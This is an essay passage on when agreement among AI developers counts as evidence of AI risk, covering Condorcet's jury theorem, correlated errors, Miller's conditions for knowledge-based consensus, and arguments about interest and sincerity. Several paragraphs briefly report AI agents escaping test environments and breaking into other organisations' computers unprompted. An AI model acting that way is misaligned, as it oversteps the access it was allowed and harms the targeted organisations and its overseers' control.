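The 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI used the same site as the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, but the conditions were different. The biologists met to replace a pause that was already in force, and a funder later made their principles a condition of its grants. The AI meeting had no pause to replace, and no funder turned its principles into grant terms. The biologists had also asked one another to stop two particular kinds of experiment, and a colleague down the corridor could usually tell whether someone had complied.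 It would be much harder to tell whether an AI laboratory was cutting corners on safety.

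## When agreement among developers counts as evidence

Most outsiders can't test a frontier model themselves, so when many developers agree about a risk, outsiders have to decide how much that agreement should change their minds.

### The jury theorem and its premises

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a large group. Suppose an odd number of people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same chance, *p*, of being right. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. In the cascade example, each of the 101 researchers had evidence that was right 60% of the time. If they had voted on that evidence, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

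The argument, now known as the Condorcet jury theorem, rests on four premises:

1. Everyone answers the same question, and it has a right answer. People who sign a letter about "AI risk" may have quite different questions in mind.
2. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If *p* is 40%, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.
3. Each voter says what he or she believes, which some laboratory staff have reasons not to do.
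4. The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about whether the next one is.

A careful pollster could do much to satisfy the first and third premises by asking a precise question and promising anonymity. The second premise can be barely true without much harm, because a large number of voters makes up for weak individual judgement. If *p* is only 51%, a majority of 10,001 independent voters is still right about 98% of the time.

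Adding more developers does not help satisfy the fourth premise. If 101 developers all take their view from one report that has a 60% chance of being right, their majority has a 60% chance of being right, and so would a majority of 10,001. Real developers don't all depend on one report, but many have read the same few books, taken the same courses, worked for the same employers and watched similar models.

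### How many opinions are there?

Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, everybody makes the same error. The variance of the group's average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one person's estimate. For *m* independent people it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

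*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here is what it gives for the 1,134 names on the saved copy of the July 2026 statement on pacing.

| Average correlation *r* | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,134 |
| 0.01 | about 92 |
| 0.1 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

If the correlation between developers' opinions is *r*, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.1, a million signatures would count as no more than ten independent opinions.

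Correlation within companies alone would have a large effect. About a third of the possible pairs of people on the July list share an employer. If colleagues' errors had a correlation of 0.2 and people at different companies erred independently, *r* would be about 0.07, and the 1,134 people would count as about 15 independent people.

Nobody knows what *r* is for AI developers. We can't infer it from how much they agree, because people who are all correct also agree, without sharing any errors. To estimate it, someone would have to ask many developers a long series of questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how well next year's models will do on a given test. For a large group, *r* is then roughly the squared error of the group's average forecast divided by the squared error of a typical member's forecast, both averaged over all the questions. If those figures were 10 and 100,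 *r* would be about 0.1. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects forecasts from a panel of experts and could probably estimate *r* for that panel. But people who make unrelated mistakes about test scores might still all make the same mistake about catastrophe.

The formula also gives slightly too little weight to agreement among people who learn from each other. An engineer who checks a colleague's argument line by line, and would have objected to a mistake, adds some evidence even if the argument persuades her. A list of names doesn't distinguish her from someone who signed because the colleague did, and who adds almost nothing.

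### Miller's three conditions

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller distinguishes agreement based on knowledge from agreement that comes from luck, social pressure or a common interest. He argues that knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold. The people who agree share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their words. They have several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. They are also socially diverse, so no single interest or prejudice is likely to explain their agreement.

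How developers do on this test depends on the claim. A narrow claim from 2026 is that current AI agents can escape a test environment and break into other organisations' computers without being asked to. A much broader one is that AI may well kill everyone within about ten years.

The narrow claim does well on standards, since break-ins leave records and engineers mostly agree on what counts as one. The broad claim does badly because its wording is vague and the probabilities attached to it are rough. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that developers think AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad and complains that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*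 (2026), people inside a laboratory may use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance at 10–20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anybody who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

Even "safety" has no agreed meaning. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a White House blueprint that treated discrimination as a safety problem with a Californian bill that was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to work together on it without agreeing what it is. A term this loose helps gather signatures, but the resulting agreement is less likely to meet Miller's first condition.

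The evidence for the narrow claim comes from several sources. Financial Express' *Apocalypse vs acceleration* lists disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in July, Meta in August and Google in September, and Hugging Face had caught one of the intrusions itself. What the incidents mean is still open to doubt. Noah Smith, a computer scientist interviewed with four University of Washington colleagues in UW News' *Q&A* (2026), said that people had heard about the beast getting out of its cage but knew too little about the cage. He pointed to Anthropic's own finding that its models' behaviour depended heavily on the tools and access they had. The broad claim rests mostly on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, and the incidents support only the first steps of that reasoning.

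Social diversity is harder to judge. Frazier argued in 2024 that the AI safety community was hard to dismiss as insular, since its members came from many countries and professions and some stood to lose from strict regulation. The developers are a narrower group. The best support for the narrow claim comes from people who dislike the developers' story but accept much of it. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist in the same UW News interview, is dismissive of talk of a "runaway AI", yet she found the break-ins somewhat alarming because companies were running complex systems without ordinary safeguards.

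The narrow claim meets Miller's conditions fairly well. The broad claim doesn't, so developers' agreement is a poor reason for an outsider to believe it, though it could still be true.

### The argument from interest

Many critics think self-interest explains the warnings better than knowledge does. In an interview for *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Timnit Gebru called them "a ploy for regulatory capture" by companies that should be held liable under existing laws. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for a campaign group, uses "criti-hype" to mean criticism that advertises a technology's power. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a third suspicion, that the companies want an excuse to spend less on a race none of them can win.

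The best reply is that the warnings are expensive for those who give them. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. As marketing, that would be "a massive failure". The reply is stronger for employees than for executives, who might accept a bad month in exchange for rules that keep competitors out. Employees who quit and speak out can also gain from it, through podcasts, book deals and campaign jobs, though these are probably worth less than the shares some of them give up.

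Self-interest also gives people reasons to play down the danger. An engineer paid partly in shares loses money if governments slow the industry, and so does a company that sells chips to AI developers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense", according to Financial Express. Money may not be the only influence. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz said in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are, and that the people who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions.

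Plenty of people with no shares in AI companies are sceptical too, including some of the industry's fiercest critics, and Huang's motive doesn't make him wrong. There is also some evidence that owning shares doesn't reliably stop people from voicing concern. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more worried, and they presumably own more of the company. But he was describing his own industry from the inside, and many senior people at Anthropic were worried before the company existed.

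An outsider can judge a warning by asking how likely the person would be to give it if there were no danger. This works better than cancelling one motive against the other. Suppose an executive would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings also bring attention. An engineer whose career would be at risk if she spoke out would warn the public 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it weren't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of real danger should move to about 13% after hearing the executive's warning, or to about 53% after hearing the engineer's instead.

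These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 2%, which has to include the chance that the engineer is sincere but mistaken. If such mistakes are common enough to raise it to 15%, her warning is no stronger evidence than the executive's.

### Critics who think the warnings are sincere and wrong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think mistakes of that kind are the neglected explanation. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they complain that people treat those who raise the alarm as either good geniuses or evil ones. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, the safety community backed him so unanimously that many outsiders suspected coordination. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, and think the community was already anxious and had been waiting for a newsworthy event. If they are right,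 the unanimity was genuine but may have had a common cause, which is what a high *r* means.

They think AI will matter "only" as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it mainly amplifies risks societies already neglect. They consider Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying, and five years ago one of them was teaching students about a long internet collapse. They want money spent on resilience, and they doubt that better-aligned models would solve problems such as engineered pandemics.

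*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo works, argues at length against this view. Among other things, it rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems well enough without aligning them. In a guide to their thesis on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. If so, agreement among people who share a worldview is mainly evidence that they share it. Both sides can at least measure how fast AI spreads.

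In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also object to using probabilities of extinction in public policy. They say a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic by counting how often similar events have happened, deducing it from a theory, or offering a personal judgement. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar events to count and no accepted theory, so only judgement is left. This is a strong objection to a government relying on a figure like 10%, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because a government that does nothing is also guessing the odds.

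Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety specialist at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint, drawing on safety engineering. According to Mediafax's Romanian summary of a *WIRED* article, she says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete dangers, such as unreliable AI in nuclear operations, need rigorous assessment. She also pointed out that risk assessment is an existing field with its own standards and methods, according to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

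The builders of the atomic bomb met such a standard. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how, in 1942, they worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it could not. AI developers have no comparable equations for a system more capable than any they have built. Khlaaf's standard therefore suits a nuclear plant, but if nobody may raise a danger until they can quantify it, people will hear about the least understood dangers last.

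### Present harms and shared problems

Researchers in AI ethics often object more to which risks developers discuss than to what developers conclude about them. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Landymore reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci kept hearing people at the 2025 NeurIPS conference discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction" but hardly mention harms such as chatbot addiction. Lennard (2026) makes the same criticism in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, citing data centres and AI in war as neglected concerns. This criticism fits the public debate better than it fits researchers in general, who in surveys report more worry about false information than about badly chosen goals. Landymore also quotes the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that many developers at the conference were thinking about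 tangible problems, while the prominent ones talked about imagined ones.

If the criticism is right, the developers' agreement could be accurate and still mislead people about what deserves attention, because being right about one risk isn't evidence about the risks they never examined.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose a way for the safety and ethics communities to work together, even though few researchers write papers with people from the other community. They describe four ways the two sides deal with each other: trying to discredit one another, refusing to engage, sharing conferences while talking past each other, and "critical bridging", which means mapping their disagreements and cooperating where they can. They recommend critical bridging and suggest starting from shared problems without first reconciling worldviews.

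To find the problems the two fields share, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and one of them labelled each paper's risks and remedies from its title and abstract. Both fields studied opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, poor records of training data and malicious use, though often for different reasons. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations of a model's decisions so that someone could be held accountable for its failures, while safety researchers wanted to prevent those failures. The two fields' abstracts also grew more similar over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have made everyone's style more alike.

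The labels depend on one person's reading of abstracts, and the collection leaves out the forums where much of the safety debate happens. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also chose not to study the conflicts over values and funding that may keep the fields apart. Still, the overlaps between the fields are a good place to look for agreement that counts as evidence. Suppose a safety researcher who expects superintelligence soon and an ethics researcher who thinks it is a fantasy both conclude that a certain benchmark exaggerates what models can do. They are unlikely to have made the same mistake for the same reason, so their opinions count as nearly two independent pieces of evidence.

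### Building a system and forecasting its effects

The science writer Philip Ball objects to the assumption that the people who make AI must know best. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how the news "constructed" expertise after Coxon resigned. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he goes further and claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

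Agreement among developers seems to be better evidence about what AI can do than about how it will affect society. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, AI experts underestimated AI progress, but by less than the superforecasters did. Developers get constant feedback on what models can do, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that this kind of feedback, in a reasonably predictable environment, makes expert intuition trustworthy. Nobody gets feedback on how societies respond to superhuman AI. Philip Tetlock found in a long study of political forecasting, published in 2005, that specialists predicted events in their own field about as accurately as well-informed amateurs did, so knowing a subject may not help much with forecasting where it will lead.

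A forecast of extinction by 2030 involves both kinds of question. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) separates four steps: developers would have to build a dangerous capability, someone would have to deploy it, it would have to defeat the safeguards, and it would then have to eliminate humanity. Developers know most about the first step and a good deal about the third. They have no special knowledge of how governments, armies or hospitals would react in the last.

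Davila Montenegro also warns against simply multiplying guesses for each step, because the uncertainties may be linked. If four steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance of all four happening is about 6%. If one thing, such as a sudden leap in capability, would bring about all four together, that chance could be as high as 50%. Two developers could therefore give the same probability for every step and still differ eightfold on the probability of the outcome.

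Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon contained a claim of each kind. He said that Anthropic did not have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and since he would know, his word is nearly enough to establish it. He also estimated the chance of extinction, and a thousand colleagues who agreed with his estimate would add much less evidence than you might expect from so many people.
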